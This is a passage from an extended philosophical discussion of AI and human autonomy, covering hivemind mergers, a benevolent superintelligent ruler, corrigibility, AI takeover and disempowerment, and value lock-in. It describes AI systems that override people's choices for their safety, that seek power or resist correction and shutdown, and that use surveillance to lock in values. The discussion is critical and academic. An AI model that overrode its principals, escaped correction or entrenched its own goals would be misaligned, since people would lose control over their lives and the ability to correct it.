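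The argument is less reassuring for people dealing with a powerful AI. A system that can control its successors doesn't need to set them a good example, and people who can no longer threaten to leave have little bargaining power. Ngo admits that his ideas are speculative, and they have no satisfactory mathematics yet. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a theory in which the whole and its parts are both agents, rather than one in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract.

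### The case for a hivemind

The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, 2020) argue that people should take much closer mergers seriously. They distinguish two kinds of unity. People have rational unity to the extent that they share beliefs, desires and intentions, as couples and companies already do to some degree. They have phenomenological unity to the extent that they share experiences, for example if a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. The members of a hivemind in the broad sense form an additional agent but may remain individuals. In the narrow sense, they have dissolved into that agent, and nobody could recover them as separate people.

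Danaher and Petersen's first argument is for what they call axiological openness, a willingness to consider different values:

1. Moral norms have changed dramatically over time and differ between cultures.
2. If so, we should accept that our present norms may be wrong, and be willing to consider or try others.
3. The Western liberal commitment to individualism is one of our present norms.
4. We should therefore be open to alternatives to it, including a hivemind society.

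In support, Danaher and Petersen note that many European men of the late 1700s would have endorsed slavery, and that the moral importance of the individual is a fairly recent idea. Some Buddhist traditions deny that there is a self. The philosopher Tim Christie objects that a society like the Borg, the hivemind in *Star Trek*, would be too alien for us to judge. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could approach it in small steps and judge each one by the values they already had.

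Danaher and Petersen claim only that the argument gives us a reason to consider hiveminds, and it does. But ending slavery and giving women legal rights protected individuals from being treated as parts of somebody else's household or estate, so this history isn't evidence of a move towards hiveminds. Small steps aren't a guarantee either, since each step may change the values by which people judge the next one.

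Their second argument is that a hivemind could be desirable. They don't claim that it would be best, or that nothing would be lost, only that it would provide enough of certain goods to make up for significant losses. They name four:

- Intimacy. Even lovers can't fully enter each other's minds, and shared experience would remove that barrier.
- Achievement. Modern science already needs large teams whose papers no single member fully understands, and closer unity would help people solve harder problems.
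- Impartiality. Belief in a separate self encourages selfishness, and people who saw each other as parts of one mind would have less reason to favour themselves.
- Meaning. A collective could feel satisfaction or create things of value, and joining it would connect people to something larger that might outlive their bodies.

These goods support partial mergers better than complete ones. Intimacy seems to need two people, so it would end if they became one. Danaher and Petersen dispute this, because they think that what we want from intimacy is for the barriers between people to disappear. But someone who longs to know her husband's thoughts may still want him to exist as a separate person. Achievement depends mainly on rational unity, and a research team can have a good deal of that without sharing any experiences. On Danaher and Petersen's definition, a hivemind could consist of just two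 people, who might be as selfish towards everyone else as any individual is. And a group can outlast its members without keeping them alive, as a company can outlast its founder.

One of the three objections Danaher and Petersen answer is that individualism isn't easy to give up. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that because each of us has one body, we have to settle our conflicting motives and act as one agent, whatever the metaphysics of the self. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change these facts, as both critics accept. They also point to people who don't feel strongly attached to a continuing self, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, and suggest that a hivemind might simply be a larger individual. Strawson's example gives them less support than they need, because a person who feels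 little connection to his past may still object if someone else decides what he does this afternoon.

A second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes have already subordinated individuals to the group, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen reply that those regimes had other aims, such as ending capitalism or building an ethnically pure state, and that they used coercion and excused present suffering by promising a utopia. The point about aims is fair, but the temptations to coerce people and excuse their suffering could arise again if the leaders of a half-formed hivemind claimed to speak for everyone in it. Berlin's warning about people who speak for another person's "real" self would then apply almost literally.

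Even a voluntary merger would make it hard to represent everyone fairly. Suppose the 60 merged completely and the 40 voted against them on the ten public questions. If each mind has one vote, the hivemind loses by 40 to 1. If it keeps the votes of everyone who joined, it wins by 60 to 40, and the 40 can no longer try to win over a few of its members individually. Neither count seems right, because giving people equal votes requires knowing how many people there are.

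### Consenting to a merger

The third objection concerns consent. Danaher and Petersen oppose forcing anybody into a hivemind, but a critic may answer that consent means nothing in a society without individuals. Danaher and Petersen reply that most of us still live among individuals and should respect the morality of the world we are leaving. A critic may also argue that nobody can validly consent to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave keeps her sense of being an individual but loses her freedom. If a merged person keeps enough individuality, she should be free to withdraw. If she keeps none, joining is more like suicide or euthanasia, and those who think people can rationally consent to their own deaths should accept this choice too.

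It seems that a person can autonomously choose to give up her separate autonomy, because her own reasons may favour ending her life as a separate individual. A dying woman, for example, might join a hivemind so that some of her memories survive. Her consent may make the merger permissible, but it doesn't make her autonomous afterwards or make the hivemind's later decisions hers.

The comparison with suicide also overlooks that a hivemind would still have the woman's memories and skills, and perhaps her body, whereas nobody goes on thinking with a dead person's brain. Danaher and Petersen count this in favour of merging, because valuable parts of her survive. It also means she is consenting to whatever the hivemind may later do with those parts, which she can't foresee.

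Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm debated the subject in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021). One suggestion in the debate is that merging may be a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that we can't rationally evaluate until we have had it. If so, nobody could give fully informed consent to merging. This alone can't be a decisive objection, since people choose to become parents without knowing what it will be like. But future parents can ask other parents, while after a complete merger only the hivemind would remain to say whether it was worth it, and its answer might be biased if it wants new members.

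People might also join because they can't afford to stay out. If merged groups solve problems as well as Danaher and Petersen hope, employers may prefer them, and someone who refused to merge might struggle to find work. Ruth's consent would mean little if her alternative were poverty, and more if people who stayed separate could still earn a living and take part in public life.

The answer depends heavily on whether Ruth can leave. If she can leave whenever she likes, joining is more like entering a monastery than like dying, because she follows the group's decisions only while she still agrees. If she can't leave, the worst case may be a partial merger, in which enough of her remains to want her own life back but too little to get it. That is close to the slavery that Danaher and Petersen wanted to distinguish from merging.

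A right to leave is harder to protect in a hivemind than in a monastery. Ruth's wish to leave would have to form in a mind she shares with people who may want her to stay, and they could weaken that wish without physically confining her. One safeguard would be to disconnect every member at regular intervals, for long enough to think alone, and reconnect only those who ask. Ruth would also need a home and an income to return to, and enough memories of her own to be recognisably the person who joined.

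Danaher and Petersen advise trying moderate degrees of merging before any irreversible step, which makes sense if the trial includes separations like these. Without them, a long trial could change Ruth so much that her consent to the next step would be partly other people's. After a complete merger, a right to leave would no longer protect her, because no separate person would remain to use it.

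## Freedom under a benevolent superintelligent ruler

Suppose a sovereign AI has solved every problem of aggregation. It knows what people want, gives each group a fair share, disregards hostile preferences and wishes everyone well. People could still object to paternalism, if the AI overrides their choices for their own good, or to domination, because it could override their choices whenever it liked, even if it never does. The AI can avoid paternalism by leaving people alone, but they would still depend on its continuing to do so.

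### Machines that mean well

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), is about paternalism without malice. Underhill sells household robots in a small town until a rival firm arrives with "humanoids", all controlled by one great brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its service. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, but it tells him the Prime Directive makes this impossible. When he drives through a stop light, another humanoid pulls him over. It doesn't punish him, but explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

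The directive lists serving, obeying and guarding without ranking them, and the humanoids put guarding first. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares with the directive, make that ranking explicit. Asimov's robots must obey orders unless obeying would conflict with keeping people from harm. Under either set of rules, the machines would not obey the order "let me drive" if they considered driving harmful.

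The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm. According to Aberystwyth University, they are prepared to use permanent tranquillisation or lobotomy to promote general happiness. Troynovant describes brain operations that remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. Someone who has had such an operation no longer wants anything the humanoids forbid. A system that measured only how well it satisfied people's current preferences would count her as a success, even though she no longer controls her own life.

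### Endorsing an aim

The humanoids give Underhill safety, which he presumably wants, as nearly everyone does. But people usually want safety as one aim among several, and they expect to decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Suppose his chance of dying on a given trip is one in a million if he drives and one in ten million if a humanoid does. A system that aims only at safety would have the humanoid drive. It would also have a reason to take over almost everything else people do, because most activities carry some risk that a more capable agent could reduce.

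Well-being is a better aim because it includes the pleasure Underhill takes in driving. The AI will let him drive only as long as it calculates that this pleasure outweighs the extra risk. If he overestimates how much he enjoys driving, the AI will stop him, and by its own standard it will be right. If the AI also counted the value of choosing for oneself, it would decide in his favour more often, but other considerations could still outweigh his claim, as with Sen's Natasha.

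An AI could instead act within Underhill's personal sphere only with his permission. It could still warn him, argue with him and offer him a driver. Some people would then die in crashes that the AI could have prevented. Anyone who rejects paternalism has to accept some preventable deaths, and far more deaths would be preventable under a superintelligence than are now. The rule covers only choices whose risks fall mainly on the person making them. Underhill's driving endangers pedestrians, so the humanoids have a better case for taking his keys than for operating on his brain.

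### Whether an aligned AI would police us

Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, ask whether an AI aligned with human values would eventually have to police those values. They point out that people treat one another, and many animals, terribly. A superintelligence that behaved no better would be dangerous, so we should want it to be ethically as well as intellectually superhuman. But an AI that kept to high moral standards might stop us from doing things we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group over strangers. If it did this skilfully enough, we might never notice the limits. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

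They acknowledge that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when societies banned slavery and child labour in factories. Their example of a present-day conflict is an AI that might allocate a health service's resources more fairly than people can, but would reduce senior doctors' discretion.

The example seems to concern power more than autonomy, because the doctors' discretion is over other people's treatment. A patient forced to have an operation would have a much stronger complaint. A ruler could also have high moral character without constantly enforcing morality. Many people think lying to friends is wrong but would object to a police force that prevented it, because they also value tolerance. An AI that had learned human values well would presumably have learned tolerance too. It would still have to decide which wrongs to tolerate, and people who disagreed with its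 decision might have no way to change it.

### Pettit's definition and Sparrow's argument

Price and Vold are mainly worried about what an AI would stop people doing. Philip Pettit's republican theory finds a loss of freedom even where nobody stops anyone. In his 1996 definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

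- It has the capacity to interfere.
- It can do so "with impunity and at will".
- The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

In 1997 Pettit replaced the second condition with "on an arbitrary basis". In his later work, interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it doesn't control it, whether or not it is capricious. He compares someone under a lenient master to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. But a law can interfere with citizens without dominating them if they control the lawmakers.

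The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to a friendly superintelligence in 2023. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. Anyone who ought to want freedom ought also to want no master.
3. Wanting no master means wanting there to be nothing that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
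5. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow concludes that research that might lead to a superintelligence should stop. The argument matters because it concerns the best case. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Luck compares this prospect to a flight. Most of us board planes, although they might crash, because we will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived, we could refuse to board without working out the odds.

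The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Sparrow supports by rejecting several ways friendliness might protect us. A dictator who interferes only in people's interests is still a dictator. Consulting people first isn't enough either, because citizens are free under a government that listens to them only if they can check it when it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test of whether people can look one another in the eye without needing to flatter or fear anyone. People couldn't do this with an AI on which their survival depended.

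The earlier premises are open to doubt. Freedom may be valuable without mattering more than everything else, and someone dying of a disease that only the AI could cure might reasonably accept a master. Many people also already have masters, such as violent husbands, employers and secret police. A superintelligence could free them from these, so their choice is between several masters and a single benevolent one. Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be only rhetorical.

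### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies by putting God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in our choices, and we could neither control nor depose him. Sparrow's reasoning applies even if God never intervenes, so anyone who accepts it should want God not to exist. Luck thinks many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, and that they should look for a false premise.

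A consistent republican could accept the conclusion about God. The cases also differ, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while people would have to build a friendly AI and then judge whether they had succeeded. People can also choose whether to build it, so they would be responsible for creating the power that dominates them.

The comparison works better against another of Sparrow's claims. He doubts that an AI would be a genuine agent if its designers made it unable to want to harm us. But Swinburne's God can't have immoral desires, and philosophers don't usually take this to mean that he isn't an agent. Most people are also incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents. A superintelligence could presumably have fixed limits on its desires and still be highly intelligent.

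Luck then rejects the first premise as it stands. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and the aliens are wiped out or enslaved. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for interference that is right.

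This wouldn't license constant policing, because an AI that tried to optimise freedom would have to weigh the good each intervention did against the freedom it took away. Luck thinks the AI should not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but should stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. She still wants child-rearing to involve as little domination as possible.

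The two futures show that some power to stop people from attacking others is worth having. They give the AI no reason to control what Ruth does in her own house, and they don't show that its power has to be unlimited, since a power confined to preventing mass murder would save the aliens. Parenting is a poor model for broader control, as Luck partly concedes, because adults can usually judge their own interests. Parents also answer to courts and neighbours, and their children grow up. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. He argues only that the loss of freedom wouldn't by itself make the existence of such an AI bad.

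### Power that an AI does not want to use

Suppose an AI could do almost anything to Ruth, but its goals rule out interfering in an adult's personal sphere without her permission, and it doesn't want to change those goals. If she refuses an assistant, the AI leaves her house alone, however sure it is about the fires.

Paternalism is no longer a problem, and the AI could still stop people from attacking one another, so it would pass Luck's test of the two futures. Sparrow would say it still dominates Ruth, because it could enter her house if it wanted to. But "could" is ambiguous here, since the AI has the means to enter but, if its goals are truly fixed, would not choose to under any circumstances. Sparrow accepts that an AI unable to act against our interests would preserve our freedom, but he doubts that anyone could build one.

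Luck quotes another definition, from Arnold and Harris, under which power over a person is arbitrary insofar as no effective rules or procedures reliably give her control over its use. By this definition, Ruth seems better off than a pet, because her refusal keeps the AI out, while a pet can't veto the decisions of even a kind owner.

A republican can answer that the veto works only because the AI is disposed to respect it. This is also partly true of human institutions. Ruth couldn't overpower the police, so if a court ruled in her favour, she would depend on officials to obey the ruling. But there are many officials, some can stop others, and voters can replace the people in charge. With a single AI, Ruth's control over her house would depend entirely on one set of goals, and no one could stop the AI from taking that control away.

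Such an AI would therefore greatly reduce domination but might not end it. If engineers could prove that its goals would never change, the remaining complaint would be weak, because it would concern only a situation that couldn't arise. Without such proof, Ruth would have to trust the AI. Unchangeable goals, however, would also preserve any mistake the designers had made in defining her personal sphere.

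### Whether an AI's gain is people's loss

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a great increase in the power of AI doesn't necessarily make people less powerful, though Sparrow's argument might suggest it does. Bales's reason is that "power" can mean different things. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more, and so can the patients. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. It can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs a team with the players' consent and for their benefit. Only illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers someone else.

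The usual argument is that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This argument is about power-to, and concluding that AI systems will disempower humans requires further claims. An AI might take people's resources, for instance, but it would have much more reason to if its goals were broad. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more resources, while one that has to give advice on a single trade within the next minute needs very few.

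An AI might also control people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. Bales thinks this is most likely within a limited range of ability, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Even then, the AI might gain more from trade than from force, as countries often do. He considers the case for radical disempowerment unproven because it depends on several speculative claims.

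Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the AI has no concern for human flourishing. Without that assumption, the outlook is even better, because a benevolent AI would presumably try to increase what people can do. But his argument doesn't answer Sparrow, because he sets aside the mere ability to dominate. Bales thinks there is a strong case that sufficiently capable and well-placed AI systems would have that ability.

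Bales also describes disenfranchisement, a loss that could occur under an AI with some concern for people. Humanity might keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems used the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people had no say. People would be like the foreign resident who runs her own life but has no vote. It is less clear that this would be bad than in the case of Ruth's house, because people don't have much say over other star systems now.

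### What could make the power legitimate

The players' relationship with their coach suggests that people might accept someone having great power over them under the right conditions. The players agreed to the coach's authority, can argue with him and can leave the team, and the club can dismiss him. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government also depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds, a condition nobody has needed to state.

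Rost considers a modest proposal in which a superintelligence would have one limited task in government, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. National and local institutions would keep all their other powers. People could constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its role would need regular renewal. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He judges the proposal by six standards: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, keeping decisions at the lowest suitable level, and resilience if something fails. He finds structural failures on four. Better design might keep decisions local and make the arrangement resilient, but he thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination call for new political theory.

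People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a far more capable AI, and they may be unable to resist the AI. These two problems affect the conditions differently.

| Condition | If people can't follow its reasoning | If people can't resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Holds in part, as with surgery | Holds only until people want to withdraw it |
| Contestability | Holds for visible results and personal refusals | Depends on the AI's willingness to listen |
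| Exit | Holds | Fails unless the AI lets people go |
| Enforceable limits | Hold if breaches are easy to see | Fail unless something else can restrain the AI |

A patient can consent to an operation without understanding surgery, as long as she knows what it is for and what might go wrong. People could perhaps consent to rule by a superintelligence in the same way. They would have to be asked, because knowing more than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy."

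In Joseph Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate, even without consent, if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand its reasoning, but they do need to judge its record. Rost thinks a superintelligence would make its record hard to judge, because it would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also influence the measures people used to judge it.

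Other people's consent can also remove a person's choice. In Williamson's story, the humanoids offer free trials, and most people are glad to sign. Underhill doesn't sign, but his customers want refunds, one of his salesmen quits and his bank refuses him another loan. Nobody has forced him to do anything, but he can no longer live as he did. A majority vote to accept a superintelligent ruler would also take that choice away from everyone who voted against it.

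A decision is contestable if people can demand the reasons for it, dispute them and get the decision changed. Rost distinguishes two obstacles. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the means to inspect it, a problem better tools might fix. It is incomprehensible if human minds couldn't follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was opaque but not incomprehensible, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could use it in sentencing if they were warned about its limits and didn't let it determine the sentence.

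Central banks show how non-experts can contest experts' decisions. Legislators may not follow every argument about interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and help to replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence the checks would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the superintelligence's performance.

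One objection is that this result is built in, because Rost defines the AI as far beyond human understanding and then tests whether people can understand it. He replies that the standards aren't rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows the standards are reasonable, but the AI still fails the comprehension test largely because of how Rost defines it. He accepts that if the AI's reasoning proved merely opaque, rather than beyond human understanding, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

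People can also check many results they couldn't have produced. For example, someone who couldn't design a vaccine can still read the results of a trial. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. Ruth's refusal is even easier to protect, because she only has to say that the house is hers, not show that the AI is wrong about fires. A large gap in understanding therefore weakens people's control over their own affairs less than their influence over public policy, though both require an AI that heeds objections.

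**Exit.** People can leave without having to understand or defeat the ruler, but they need somewhere to go. Sledge, an old man who lodges with Underhill, left the humanoids' home planet nearly fifty years ago and has fled 109 light-years, yet they open an agency in the town within days of his arrival. An AI that governed the whole world could set aside territory for people who wanted no part in its rule, which would be worth having. But if the AI could take the territory back at will, they could live there only as long as it allowed.

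**Limits that people can enforce** are the condition that comes closest to answering Sparrow, and the one that a gap in power threatens most directly. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, including being shut down. Rost sees three obvious ways to make a superintelligence corrigible, each with a problem. It might value being corrected, but giving it the right values is the problem designers started with. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence in question. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that it might decide for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. People would then again depend on its judgment.

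The Roman Republic allowed a dictator to take full command in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost says such limits worked partly because dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A superintelligence might have no comparable reason to fear anyone.

Other AI systems could supply some of the missing force. Rost thinks several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, and Bales suggests that AI systems could set up institutions that limit what any of their members can do to humans. This would resemble the courts and officials who protect Ruth now, and it would be safer than relying on one set of goals. But the systems might also make agreements that harm people. Even if people benefited from a balance that the systems maintained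 for their own reasons, they would have real control only if they could set one system against another.

Limits on an AI ruler can also weaken without anyone breaking them. Rost describes three ways this could happen: legislatures might keep handing over tasks that the AI does better, a crisis might justify new powers that people later ratify, and the boundaries of the AI's task might be too vague to hold. The first is the hardest to resist, because each step is voluntary and may be sensible. Suppose people can hand over 100 kinds of decision, and each transfer improves their lives by 1 unit. The loss of control makes their lives worse by 0.02 for the first transfer, 0.04 for the second, and so on up to 2 for the last. People who stop at 50 are better off by 24.5. If they assume that every transfer does as little harm as the first, they will hand over all 100 and end up worse off by 1 than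 if they had handed over none. A constitution could reserve some decisions for people even where an AI would make them better, and people would be wise to choose those decisions while they still know how to make them.

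## How values could be locked in

A constitution that reserves some decisions for people makes those decisions hard to give away, but later generations can still amend it or overthrow the government that enforces it. With advanced AI, a group might be able to fix its values so firmly that nobody would ever do either.

### Stability, entrenchment and lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) call a feature of the world very stable if it is very likely to last for a very long time. They define lock-in as the event after which only a few of the ways such a feature could have turned out remain at all likely. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which, for at least millions of years, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are unlikely to adopt any others.

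Values that change slowly aren't necessarily locked in. A village may keep its marriage customs for a thousand years even though any generation could have dropped them. Ordinary constitutional entrenchment only makes change harder. If the 100 people adopt a charter that takes a two-thirds vote to amend, they need 67 votes to change it instead of 51. The judges and police who uphold the charter will also eventually be replaced by people who may see things differently.

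Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who counts as able to make the change. For example, an AI designed to dislike some change might have the means to make it but never do so. But they admit that their own definition treats two very different cases alike. In one, a ruler fixes his first guess about how people should live. In the other, a society has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains willing to. The difference matters a lot for autonomy, because only people in the second society still live by their own reasons.

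Some lock-in may be welcome. People might want basic human rights to last forever, and they may need some stability to stop anyone from locking in something worse. An institution could also be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as votes or moral reflection.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Some past rulers tried to make their values or their rule permanent and failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except one, but the old religion gradually returned after his death, and people demolished many of his monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before the Allies defeated it. Other attempts failed because successors had different values, soldiers joined revolts, or inventions such as the printing press helped new beliefs spread.

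Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these sources of change. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

An institution must first remember its goal, and writing preserves too little of what the goal meant to do this. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But an institution could store a whole mind that understands its goal and consult it about new cases. Copying protects the stored mind from errors. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution corrects all copies to match the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With seven, it is wrong about once in 2.9 million. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so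 the institution would also have to keep the copies far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

An institution with a locked-in goal must also act on it. Human institutions depend on staff with wishes of their own, while an AGI-based one could use systems that share its aims. These systems would still have to learn about the world, and learning might change their values. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and have them compare conclusions. It could also ban any line of thought that tended to change its systems' values. Such a ban could let even an incoherent set of values survive, because nobody would be allowed to do the philosophy that would expose the incoherence.

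Finally, it must withstand disasters and rivals. If it already had overwhelming military and economic power, it could use loyal AI systems to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power or escaping into space.

| What has to happen | Kind of claim | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The goal survives without errors | Engineering | Solid, according to Finnveden and colleagues |
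| AI systems adopt the goal and keep it | Engineering | Less certain, since nobody yet knows how to ensure this |
| A dominant institution survives disasters and rivals | Mostly engineering | Solid, except against alien civilisations |
| Some institution becomes dominant | Political | Assumed, for example through an agreement among most of the world's powers |
| Whoever controls it wants its goal fixed | Political | Argued only briefly |

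Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop all progress if necessary. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, which leaves open how likely it is.

They give some reasons to expect lock-in. If the world had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a permanent lock-in, the chance that it had done so would be 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. The yearly chance might instead fall towards zero, but they think this would itself mean that somebody had stabilised something. AI could also help countries that distrust one another keep an agreement, because they could jointly build a system to enforce it. That would be good for peace, but it could also bind people to the bargaining positions of one year long after everyone who made the bargain had died.

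Values could become locked in gradually, without a single decision to make them permanent. Leaders might want enough stability to survive a period in which AI made political change dangerously fast. Once they had built the necessary controls, they could extend them from decades to centuries with little further effort, and it might be impossible to identify the day on which the values became locked in.

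### Weights chosen once

An AI that aggregates preferences could lock values in even if its designers didn't intend to preserve any particular values. The designers have to choose whose preferences to count, how to extrapolate them and how to weigh them. If they make these choices only once and give the system the power to defend them, the choices will last as long as the system does.

Suppose the system divides every set of ten public questions in proportion to the original split, six for the A side and four for the B side, and stores these weights as part of its goal. Over the next thirty years, 20 people change their minds, so 60 now want B and 40 want A. The new majority still gets four decisions in ten. If the majority asks for new weights and the system also settles that request by a weighted vote, the majority loses, because the 40 people who want A have 60 per cent of the weight.

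A better system would store the rule and count opinions again each time, which would give the B side six decisions. But the list of people can also go out of date. If half of the original 100 have died, 100 others have been born and the system has never added anyone, 50 people are deciding for 150. Even if the system adds the newcomers, its method of extrapolation may push each new generation's idealised wishes in the same direction, for example by always presenting the arguments about independence before the arguments about fires.

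Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) allows for moral growth by predicting it. Suppose a system using CEV predicts that, on reflection, most people would favour A. Thirty years later, people have reflected and most favour B. A system that still relies on its original prediction will treat their view as the result of inadequate reflection. People can correct the system only if it extrapolates again from their current views, or if its original extrapolation gave them the power to overrule it.

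Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) escapes lock-in if the extrapolated will includes a wish to stay open to revision by actual people. It might well, since many people value that openness now. But the design doesn't guarantee it, and the designers' original choices determine whether it happens.

### Preferences that a system helps to create

Counting opinions again creates a different danger, because the system may have influenced them. Suppose its answers favour A, as a chatbot's may after training on a 60–40 split, and each year they persuade a tenth of the remaining B supporters to switch to A. The system counts everyone's opinions again every year and applies proportional approval voting.

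| Years of use | People who want B | Questions the B side gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 0 |

The minority loses its share even though every count is accurate and the rule treats everybody equally. Frozen weights would have protected that share, but they were the problem when people changed their minds for themselves.

People also change their minds for good reasons, and the 32 who did so here may have heard better arguments. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers need to ask both whether a system satisfies people's preferences and how it affects those preferences over time. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. An assistant might satisfy Ruth's wish for an easier evening while gradually weakening her sense of herself as someone who manages alone.

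A survey of research in psychology and economics describes several ways values could be locked in. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak. The wording of a question also affects the answer. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. A system that wrote the questions for its own annual count could therefore change the result without saying anything false.

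Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate this influence so that people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. These aims are sensible, but people's acceptance is a weak test if the system has also shaped how they reflect. The patients of Williamson's humanoids, for example, were content after their operations. One AI could also advise nearly everybody, which makes it different from the schools that Kanwal and Tran cite, along with public health campaigns, as already shaping preferences on purpose. Schools differ from one another, and pupils hear other views at home.

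### Evidence for a feedback loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studied a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people and then learn from the result. The paper defines "lock-in" as a set of beliefs or values becoming dominant and persistent, though not necessarily for millions of years.

In one mathematical model of lock-in, an AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same quantity, such as the number of house fires that AI assistants prevent each year. Each person makes her own observations and tells the AI her overall estimate and how confident she is in it. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her observations twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her overconfident estimate.

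Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies old confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a false answer determined largely by its early errors. With 100 people and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

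The threshold is easier to cross in the model than in practice. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data may also weaken the loop. The model also concerns questions with a true answer. A similar loop could make people agree on a question such as where the road should go, but we couldn't call their conclusion false.

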